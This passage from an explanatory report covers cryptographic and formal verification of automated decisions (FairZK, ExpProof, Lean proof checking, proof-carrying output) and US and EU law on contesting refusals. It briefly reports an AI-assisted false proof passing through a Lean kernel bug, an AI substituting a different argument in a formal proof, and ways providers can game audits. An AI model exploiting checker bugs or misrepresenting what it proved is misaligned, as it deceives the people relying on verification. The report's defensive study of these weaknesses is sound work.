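| 90 and 75 | 15 points | 0.83 |
| 60 and 45 | 15 points | 0.75 |
| 20 and 5 | 15 points | 0.25 |

Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid. Suppose 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would have repaid, and everyone the bank approved was among them. The bank then approved 60 of the 80 (75%) and 45 of the 50 (90%), so the first group is worse off by this measure. Cryptography offers no way to choose between the measures, but a law that requires bias audits can prescribe one. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure in lending, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

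### FairZK: bounding the gap from the weights

Proving a decision for every person in a dataset becomes very slow when the model is large. The system in *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates from the model's weights how far apart the results for two groups could be, so it doesn't have to prove any individual decisions. It needs only two facts about each input: how much its average differs between the groups, and the furthest anyone is from their own group's average.

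With the loan formula, each group's average income and debt are enough to work out the gap in average scores, so nobody has to look at individual applications. If men in the bank's area have an average income of 36 and an average debt of 10, and women have averages of 34 and 12, then men score higher on average by 0.01 × 2 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.06.

Logistic regression, the simplest model FairZK handles, adds a complication. It passes the score through an S-shaped curve to get an output between 0 and 1, so the average output also depends on how widely people are spread around the average. FairZK makes an allowance for this:

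gap ≤ L × |Σ wᵢ × δᵢ| + 2L × Σ |wᵢ| × Δᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of input i, δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages, and Δᵢ is the furthest that anyone is from their group's average. L is the curve's steepest slope, which is 0.25.

Suppose the bank puts its loan score through this curve, and everyone's income is within 30 of their group's average and their debt within 20. The bound is then 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.5 × (0.01 × 30 + 0.02 × 20) = 0.015 + 0.35 = 0.365. If most people are close to their group's average, the real gap is about 0.014, so nearly all of the bound is allowance for people who are far from it.

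In a neural network, the allowances build up from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues call the final bound a fairness score. They tested it on three standard datasets: Adult (income), German (credit) and COMPAS (reoffending). For each type of model, they trained three versions, from least to most fair.

| Models | Measured gap | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.192, 0.074, 0.048 | 10.32, 8.87, 1.17 |
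| Adult, neural network | 0.138, 0.095, 0.007 | 98.37, 56.99, 54.79 |
| German, neural network | 0.087, 0.049, 0.014 | 2,021.59, 1,590.23, 301.22 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.249, 0.161, 0.000 | 172.99, 65.43, 9.95 |

Two approval rates cannot differ by more than 1, and every score is above 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. Zhang and colleagues say the scores are useful for comparing models with the same architecture and the same population statistics, and within each row the score does fall as the gap falls. The score is still a crude guide, because in the second row it hardly changed when the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007. Comparisons between rows can be badly misleading, since a German model with a gap of 0.014 scored worse than a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.249. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for the size of the network or publishing reference scores for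 public models.

A bank could also lower its fairness score without changing any decisions. FairZK bounds the gap between the groups' average outputs, but an applicant's result depends on which side of the cut-off they fall. If a bank with a logistic regression model divides every weight by 100 and adjusts the cut-off to match, it approves the same people, but its fairness score falls to a hundredth of what it was.

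The system is fast, however. For a network with 47 million weights, FairZK took 343 seconds to generate a proof on one core of a laptop. Checking the proof took 16 seconds, and the file was about 1.2 GB. Most of the computation goes into proving each layer's spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch its input. Computing this inside the proof would take about F³ steps for a layer with F rows, so the provider computes all the stretch factors and their directions outside the proof, then proves they are correct, which takes about F² steps. A dishonest provider might try to hide the largest factor by listing a smaller one twice. The proof prevents this by requiring all the directions to be at right angles to one another, so none can be left out.

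For networks of about this size, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,227 days to prove every decision on a dataset. OATH, an earlier system that proves a sample of 7,600 decisions, would take an estimated 115 days. But those methods measure the gap in real decisions, while FairZK gives a bound too loose to exclude anything. Proving every decision is practical with a small network. Zhang and colleagues did it in 40 seconds for all 45,222 people in the Adult dataset. A bank whose credit model is that small would do better to prove the actual gap.

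### Who supplies the data

Both approaches need facts about people, and a bank that chose those facts itself could choose ones that favour it. Some systems do not address this problem. For example, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which concerns how well a model generalises to new data, assumes that the dataset is authenticated and excludes forged datasets from its threat model.

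FairZK can take its averages from published census figures, but these describe everyone in an area, and loan applicants may be different. The furthest distance from the average is also a poor statistic for a whole country, since a single billionaire could determine the figure for income. Alternatively, a third party can commit to a private dataset and prove that it calculated the figures correctly, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult dataset. The bank never sees the records, so it cannot tune its model to them.

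It is important to keep the records from the bank because a model can do well on data its provider already knows and badly on other data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a provider could certify a model as over 99% accurate on a known audit dataset when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, but the proof covered only the audit dataset. Six of the nine published certification systems they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

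Their remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws fresh data at random and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves the result on that data.

Suppose the provider claims an error rate of at most 5%. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor can accept the model if the measured rate is at most 7%. The chance of rejecting a model that meets the 5% standard is then below one in a thousand, and so is the chance of accepting one whose true rate is above 9%. Halving the two-percentage-point margins on either side of the 7% threshold takes 40,000 cases.

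The same reasoning applies to the approval ratio. With 10,000 fresh applicants from each group, the auditor would know each approval rate to within two percentage points. If the measured rates were still 0.60 and 0.45, the true ratio would be between about 0.69 and 0.81. But the auditor would need new applicants for the next audit, because the bank would have seen these.

Couteau and colleagues reduce the auditor's share of the work. For the auditor to catch a claimed approval rate that is off by more than g, the bank has to run its model on roughly 1/g² people, but the auditor needs to recheck only about 1/g people. If g is 0.01, the bank runs its model on the order of 10,000 people and the auditor rechecks on the order of 100. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 real records, and they prove that no exchange with the bank can avoid this unless the rate is close to 0 or 1.

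The method also works when people have to judge the outputs, for example to decide whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. The bank's reviewers and the auditor's may disagree, so the tolerance g has to be more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree about 3% of answers, g has to be more than six percentage points.

Using generated data takes less work. A public program generates fictional applicants from random numbers. The parties fix the program, the model and the measure before a public draw, such as a lottery, determines those numbers, so the bank cannot predict which applicants will appear. The bank runs its model on them once, and any number of auditors can then spot-check the results.

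The drawback is that the audit then covers invented people. Couteau and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Let τ be the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the generated population and the real one. A group's approval rate can then be off by as much as

2τ / (β − τ)

where β is the group's share of the generated population. If τ is 0.02, the rate for a group that makes up half the population can be off by 8 points. For a group that makes up a tenth, it can be off by 50 points, so a proven approval rate of 45% would be compatible with any real rate up to 95%. The proof does not establish τ. Someone has to do that separately, which may itself take a lot of real data.

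Providers can also prove facts about how they trained a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations over the committed data and weights. Confidential-PROFITT lets a provider prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. Neither proof shows that the training records are genuine. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that a provider could prove that every record came from a different person. They leave an efficient version to future work.

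If a model is too large for such proofs, the audit can run on secure hardware instead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which outsiders can confirm which model the hardware tested and under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. Someone still has to supply suitable test data. In lending, a regulator is probably best placed to do so, because it can demand real applications and draw a sample after the bank has committed to its model.

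### ExpProof: proving that an explanation followed the recipe

Secrecy also prevents an applicant from checking an explanation. The bank might send her the results of LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's answers on altered copies of her application. She cannot tell whether the bank ran LIME on the model that refused her, or whether it tried many settings and sent the most convenient result. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have the bank prove that it followed a fixed procedure.

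1. The bank commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to LIME's settings, such as the number of copies and the width of the neighbourhood.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the total as the key to a hash function, which determines the altered copies. Neither side can steer the choice.
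4. The bank runs the committed model on every copy and proves each result.
5. It weights the copies by their distance from the applicant, using a lookup table for the exponential function.
6. It fits the linear formula outside the proof, then proves that the fit is close to the best possible.
7. It sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and the proof.

Step 6 saves work because checking a fit is easier than finding one. For this kind of problem, the bank can supply a number and prove that no possible formula has an error below it. If its own formula's error is close to that number, no other formula could be much better, so the proof does not have to repeat the search.

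Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof with 300 copies per explanation, on networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six small trees. For the networks, generating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 KB. Those times and sizes are practical for a refusal letter, but the networks have only a few hundred weights. Proofs of inference have since become much faster, though each explanation still needs hundreds of them.

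ExpProof answers part of Bordt and colleagues' objection to explanations between opposed parties, because the bank can no longer swap models or change the settings to suit each applicant. However, a bank can prove that it ran LIME correctly and still produce a useless explanation. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 40, which gives a score of 0. Every copy within 5 of her figures scores 0.15 or less, so the bank would refuse them all. LIME's explanation of the yes-or-no decision then shows no effect of either input, as happens when the neighbourhood is too narrow.

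Yadav and colleagues offer a variant, BorderLIME, for such cases. It moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. Proving a BorderLIME explanation took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 for ordinary LIME. But the explanation describes a hypothetical person near the cut-off, perhaps someone who owes 10 instead of 40, and the model may treat that person quite differently from the applicant.

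The bank also chooses the recipe, so unless a regulator prescribes the settings, it could try many before committing and keep those that tend to produce reasons nobody will challenge. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can also train the model itself to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions, which is a harder problem. They point to proofs of training as the defence, but the bank would normally choose the training data as well.

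Günther and colleagues proved that even when a bank is honest, a correct explanation of the decision on one applicant may reveal nothing about how a flexible model treats anyone else. An applicant who suspects discrimination would learn more from a proven approval ratio on fresh data than from a proven list of slopes.

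## Checking a result without knowing how it was reached

With one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, anyone can confirm that 8051 is not a prime number. The check is the same whether someone found the factors by dividing 8051 by 23 primes in turn, by noticing that 8051 equals 90² − 7², or by asking a chatbot.

The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra output that lets anyone confirm a result without repeating the work that found it. A certificate has to cover the whole claim. If the claim is that 83 and 97 are the *prime* factors of 8051, a reader also has to confirm that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. (That is enough, because both are smaller than 11².)

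A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program has to seat wedding guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the seating plan is the certificate. If it isn't, the program can output a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last would share a table with the first, and those two have also quarrelled. A bug in the program might produce a bad certificate, but anyone who checks it will notice.

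In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from strangers and called it proof-carrying code. The program's author attaches a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiving computer works out what the rule requires at each step. For example, if the program reads item i from a list numbered 0 to 99, i must lie between 0 and 99 at that point. The computer then checks the attached proof of these conditions and runs the program only if the proof passes. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rule. The altered program may still calculate the wrong answer, since the rule covers only memory.

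### Lean and its kernel

Few mathematical claims have a certificate as short as a pair of factors, but a proof written out in full detail can serve as one. In Lean, the proof assistant that FlashProve's developers used to check their protocol, the author states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, usually with the help of programs that search for the next step. A core program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Because the kernel should reject any wrong step, the helper programs can be complicated and unreliable, and it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor or an AI model.

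The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends the strictest of these checks for them:

| Check | Problems it can catch |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the proof | Wrong or missing steps |
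| List every assumption behind the theorem | Unfinished steps in earlier results, and extra assumptions that the author slipped in |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Helper programs that added a theorem without passing it to the kernel |
| Run a tool called comparator | A subtly altered statement, malicious code, or a bug in one kernel |

The person who wants a proof writes the theorem in their own file. Comparator then checks whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, and it can use several independently written kernels to do so. It cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one the person meant.

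### OpenAI's exotic spheres

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates specify a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is its analogue with four coordinates. Two spaces match in a looser sense if there is a reversible map between them that is continuous in both directions, and in a stricter sense if there is one that is smooth in both directions. According to the conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in the looser sense also matches it in the stricter sense.

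GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to illustrate the difference between smooth equivalence and the looser kind. The function is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so is not smooth there. One unsuitable map proves little, because another might work. To show that a sphere is exotic, meaning that it is equivalent to the standard sphere only in the looser way, mathematicians have to rule out every map that is smooth in both directions. They do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, so if it differs, no such map exists.

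OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof that at least one exotic sphere exists. The papers run to about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), and the proof depends on 1,075 of OpenAI's Lean files, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). Few people will ever read those files, but a reader can rely on the theorem after reading only its final statement and the definitions it uses.

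Go Check Yourself examined that statement and found that it negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users share. That version covers any smooth four-dimensional space of the right topological type, and the entry file adds no hidden restrictions. The definitions of a smooth space and a smooth map also come from Mathlib, so they were not written to suit this proof. OpenAI's own files contain many other definitions, but an odd one that appears only inside the proof cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the theorem follows.

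An error in the statement itself would be much worse. Suppose somebody had defined smooth equivalence so that the map also had to preserve distances. An egg-shaped sphere would then not be equivalent to a round one, and Lean would accept the egg as a counterexample, making the theorem true but of no interest.

杨 reports that OpenAI did not run Lean or comparator when it merged the files into its public collection. This omission is less serious than it would be in most company announcements, because anyone can run the checker. GeekRadar reports that a separate public build ran it and the proof passed, with only Lean's standard assumptions and no unfinished steps.

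Unlike the papers, the Lean theorem does not establish that there are infinitely many exotic spheres or give the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. Its proof also uses a different method. The lead paper tells the spheres apart with an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts objects called nonabelian monopoles. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is excited about the Khovanov route, having helped to develop the programme behind it, but notes that it has no Lean proof. Morrison has published a plan for writing one and invited readers to have their AIs work on it. The conjecture is false whether or not the lead paper's argument holds, but until that argument has a Lean proof, specialists have to read it to find out whether it is correct.

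### Which theorem did Lean check?

The spheres are a favourable case, because the formal theorem is the famous one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "includes a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that it did.

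The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from translating a whole text faithfully, with every definition and argument intact. People tend to confuse these tasks, but an AI that finds a Lean proof may have replaced the written argument with a different one. The paper shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

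Their result is a good reason not to treat a Lean file as a review of the paper it accompanies, but a weaker reason to doubt the theorem. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem holds even if the written proof makes no sense, and people can usually tell what one short statement means by reading it carefully.

Software is harder to check because the statement being proved is seldom short. In 2025 an engineer at the software company Galois had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, translate a paper on concurrent programs into Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that over 60% of the resulting code consisted of definitions, which somebody would have to audit to be sure the theorems meant what they appeared to mean. The agent's conceptual mistakes were rare but caused the most trouble, because they produced no error message. Models have improved enormously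 since then, but a sceptical outsider would still have to read the definitions.

*Who Watches the Watchers* describes another project, in which ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. Later testing found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One could crash the program, and nobody had written a specification that excluded it. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

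### Trusting the kernel

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's collection of extracts from the developers' account, traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, even through comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but an older version had an unrelated one, and the false proof got past both kernels.

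The developers released a fix within days, and the exotic-sphere proof uses a later version of Lean. Bugs like this are a weakness when an AI has an incentive to find them. But they are in one public program, so people can fix each bug once and rerun old proofs. There is no comparable way to recheck the papers approved by a human referee who turns out to have been careless.

Some mathematicians object to the whole practice. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue, as they first did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem becomes credible when other people read, criticise and absorb it. They regard the October papers as pollution that uses up mathematicians' limited attention. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because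 he has not convinced himself of them.

This complaint is serious for mathematicians, who mostly want to know why something is true. It matters less to a third party who only needs to know whether a claim holds. She still has to trust Lean's developers, but they have no stake in her theorem, and outsiders keep trying to break their program.

### Models that prove their own answers

A model's average accuracy is little evidence about any single answer, so in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give each answer with a proof that a simple verification program accepts.

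Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model also has to supply two multipliers, here −1 and 3, and the verifier confirms two things:

- 6 divides both 84 and 30.
- −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A verifier who also checks that 6 divides both numbers can confirm that it is their greatest common divisor without having to search for it.

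A small model trained on examples of answers with their multipliers was right almost every time, but proved its answer only about 60% of the time. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved its answer about 96% of the time. Training improves completeness, meaning that more of the correct answers get proved. Soundness depends only on the verifier, so even a badly trained model cannot get a wrong answer accepted. The method needs a verifier for the task, and nobody knows how to write one for most questions that people ask a chatbot.

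Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to regulated decisions and call it proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate, where φ(x, y) equals 1 if output y complies for input x and 0 if it does not. The AI system must supply a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the output. The user then commits to the query, rule, output, proof, time and version of the checking program on a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and opens the commitment only in an audit.

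For the loan formula, φ could require a refusal exactly when the score is below 0.60. If the applicant's employer had signed a payslip showing her true income of 36, no valid proof of the refusal could exist. But if the only signed figure were the clerk's mistaken 30, the refusal would pass the check. Avni and colleagues do not cover the authenticity of inputs, free-form text or the correctness of the rule.

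The applicant could recalculate the result of a rule this short. Proofs are more useful when the rule is long or covers many moments in time. Avni and colleagues built three examples, on tax calculations, autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. The vehicle example uses a logic for signals that change over time, which can express rules such as "the car stays below the speed limit throughout the journey".

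### An explanation that shortens a proof

None of these methods requires an account of how the model works, but with such an account, a proof of the model's performance can take much less computation to check. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what procedure it carries out.

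Researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list.

The researchers then studied the weights and found that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. For a given largest number, the result depends mainly on how much attention the closest competing number gets and on which number comes last in the list, because the network computes its attention from that position. A proof can therefore group the lists and establish the worst case in each group, which leaves on the order of 64³ cases (about 262,000), one sixty-fourth as many.

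Still shorter proofs replaced the network's internal tables with simpler approximations. This lowered the guaranteed accuracy, because a proof has to allow for the approximation errors adding up in the worst possible way. Across 151 networks and 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the network works, and more faithful accounts of how it works gave tighter guarantees.

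This is an unusually safe use of explanation because nobody has to take the explanation on trust. If the researchers had misunderstood the network, their proof would have failed or guaranteed very little. The approach also lets people compare explanations without relying on how plausible they sound.

This approach is hard to apply to large models. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended it in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* to networks that add two numbers and take the remainder. These networks have a type of layer that the earlier ones lacked, and the researchers could bound its behaviour without working through every combination of its inputs and units. But the networks are still tiny, and small discrepancies accumulate over many layers in a large model. Both this task and the earlier one also have an undisputed right answer for every input.

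### Why a loan or parole decision has no certificate

Lending has no single standard for a correct decision. A bank might call a refusal correct if the applicant would not have repaid, if the loan would have lost money on average, or if the decision was fair to people like the applicant, and these standards can conflict. Parole decisions are even harder to check, because board members weigh the risk to the public against the prisoner's conduct and the purpose of the sentence, and two conscientious members can read the same file and disagree.

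Some of the outcomes are missing too. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank was right about 570 of the 1,000 if all of them would have, and about 970 if none would have, so its records are consistent with any accuracy from 57% to 97%.

The bank could narrow the range by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but that would cost money and produce only an average. An applicant who was refused would still have no evidence about her own case. A parole board can hardly release prisoners at random, and someone it keeps in prison cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

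Even an observed outcome may not show whether a decision was sound. If a bank lends to people who each have a 95% chance of repaying, about one in twenty will default, and those loans may still have been sensible when the bank made them.

Many parts of these decisions do have a precise specification:

| Question | Can a certificate settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the formula give 0.56 for this income and debt? | Yes, by recalculation |
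| Is 0.56 below the threshold in force that day? | Yes, given an authentic copy of the policy |
| Does the applicant live in the area the lending scheme covers? | Yes, given a signed proof of address and an exact boundary |
| Has the prisoner served a third of a nine-year sentence? | Yes, given the dates and a rule for counting time on remand |
| Would the applicant have repaid? | No, because nobody can observe it |
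| Is the risk of releasing this prisoner acceptable? | No, because people disagree about how much risk to accept |

Writing such rules exactly takes work. "Income below 30,000" could mean income before or after tax, last year's or this year's, and an authority has to choose one meaning before a program can apply the rule. Anybody can then check the result.

Judgement and proof can also be combined. A parole board could sign its finding that a prisoner poses a low risk, and software could prove that release follows from that finding, the dates and the published rules. This would separate the finding from the arithmetic, so that a prisoner who objects knows which to dispute, but it would not make the finding correct.

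### Machines in the physical world

Some researchers want to extend formal proof to AI systems that drive cars, run power grids or control laboratory equipment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

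Unlike testing, proof covers every situation the model describes, including those no tester would think of. People can also check a proof even if an AI designed the controller and nobody understands the design. AI models now write long proofs themselves, which largely answers the old objection that such proofs take experts years.

A braking controller shows both the appeal and the trouble. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

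distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. One can therefore prove that a car which always keeps 40 metres clear ahead will never hit a stationary obstacle. On ice the deceleration might be 2, and the car would need 110 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it assumes a dry road, so it would not apply to the car on ice.

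Engineers can add ice to the model. If the car measures its grip and slows to 11 metres per second, it can stop in about 36 metres even on ice. But the proof then depends on the grip sensor and on the assumption that the model omits nothing else, such as worn tyres or a child who runs into the 40 metres. Only measurements and tests can support assumptions like these. An adversary can also look for a situation that the model omits.

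The car also has to recognise an obstacle before any of this applies. Nobody has written a specification of "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. A proof that the car brakes whenever the network classifies an object as a pedestrian is useful, but it does not cover pedestrians the network misses.

Chip designers already split the work between proof and testing. They have used a computer to prove, in seven and a half hours, that a circuit for dividing numbers is correct, but they still simulate whole chips to look for faults. The same approach suits a car, with proof for the braking rule and the software that carries it out, and road tests for the tyres, the sensors and the car's ability to recognise people.

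## What the law gives people who contest an automated decision

An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal can use only what the law makes the bank give her, which under the main US and EU rules is an explanation. The evidence that would let someone check the explanation may never leave the bank. If it does, it goes to a court or regulator, usually only after she has sued or complained.

### The US refusal notice

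In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to specific reasons. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. A refusal must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must be factors the lender actually used. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

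The notice can still reveal very little. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The applicant with a recorded income of 30 and debt of 12 might therefore read only "level of income" and "level of debt". If a clerk had typed her income as 30 instead of 36, she would not find out from the notice, because it doesn't have to include the figures. When the bank has used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it, but US credit reports don't usually include income.

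The commentary also lets the lender choose how to pick the reasons, and describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed, or with everyone who applied. As with the reference in SHAP, this choice can determine whether income or debt comes out as the main reason. If there are only two inputs, the notice can list both, but if there are hundreds, the choice of method can determine which four she sees. The notice doesn't have to name the method used.

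If she sues, a court can obtain much more. Regulation B requires the lender to keep her application, the information it used to evaluate her and the statement of reasons for 25 months, and the Act allows courts to order disclosure of the lender's credit standards. A court with the formula and her file can recalculate the score and change the inputs to test the stated reasons. With other applicants' files, it can also compare how the bank treats different groups. But Regulation B does not expressly require the lender to keep a working copy of the model, and a refreshed version may not reproduce the refusal, as Han found.

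Lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on algorithms they consider too complex to explain. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), confirmed this in May 2022 (CFPB, 2022; *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covered the checklist of common reasons on the regulator's sample forms. Under this circular, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where she shops probably has to describe the purchases that counted against her, instead of ticking "purchasing history".

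On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if that was necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe specific and accurate reasons. But the CFPB no longer has a circular in effect that rejects the excuse that a model is too complex to explain.

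### The GDPR and a phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of every kind. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

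Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) traces the dispute to the drafting of the GDPR, which explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of the preamble. The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 itself gives people a right to an explanation.

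The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

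An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that judgment, refused to do so, although the agency had given CK nothing further. She then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, where a court-appointed expert listed the minimum she should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
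- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data count as the same value

The expert added that, for CK to verify all this, the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The loan example shows why other people's scores matter. If the bank falsely told the applicant that her score was 0.80 − 0.02 × debt, she would get 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56, the score in her letter. But for somebody who earns 60 and owes 12, the false formula gives 0.56, while the bank's real formula gave 0.86. The more scores CK has, the fewer false formulas will fit them all.

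The Court of Justice required less than the expert did. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, which applies even when the system is complex. The national court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

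The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice did not require this. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data, but it did not entitle her to the formula or to other people's scores. The agency must describe the procedure it "actually applied", so a false description breaks the law, but CK has no evidence of her own to prove that a description is false.

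The ruling gives a court or regulator a better chance to check the decision. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and can order the company to disclose all or part of it. The stated purpose is to decide how much CK may see, but an official with the formula and her data can also recalculate her score. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, whether or not a company claims secrecy.

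A zero-knowledge proof would let CK check the origin of her score without seeing the formula, but the ruling does not require one.

### The AI Act's explanation and its logs

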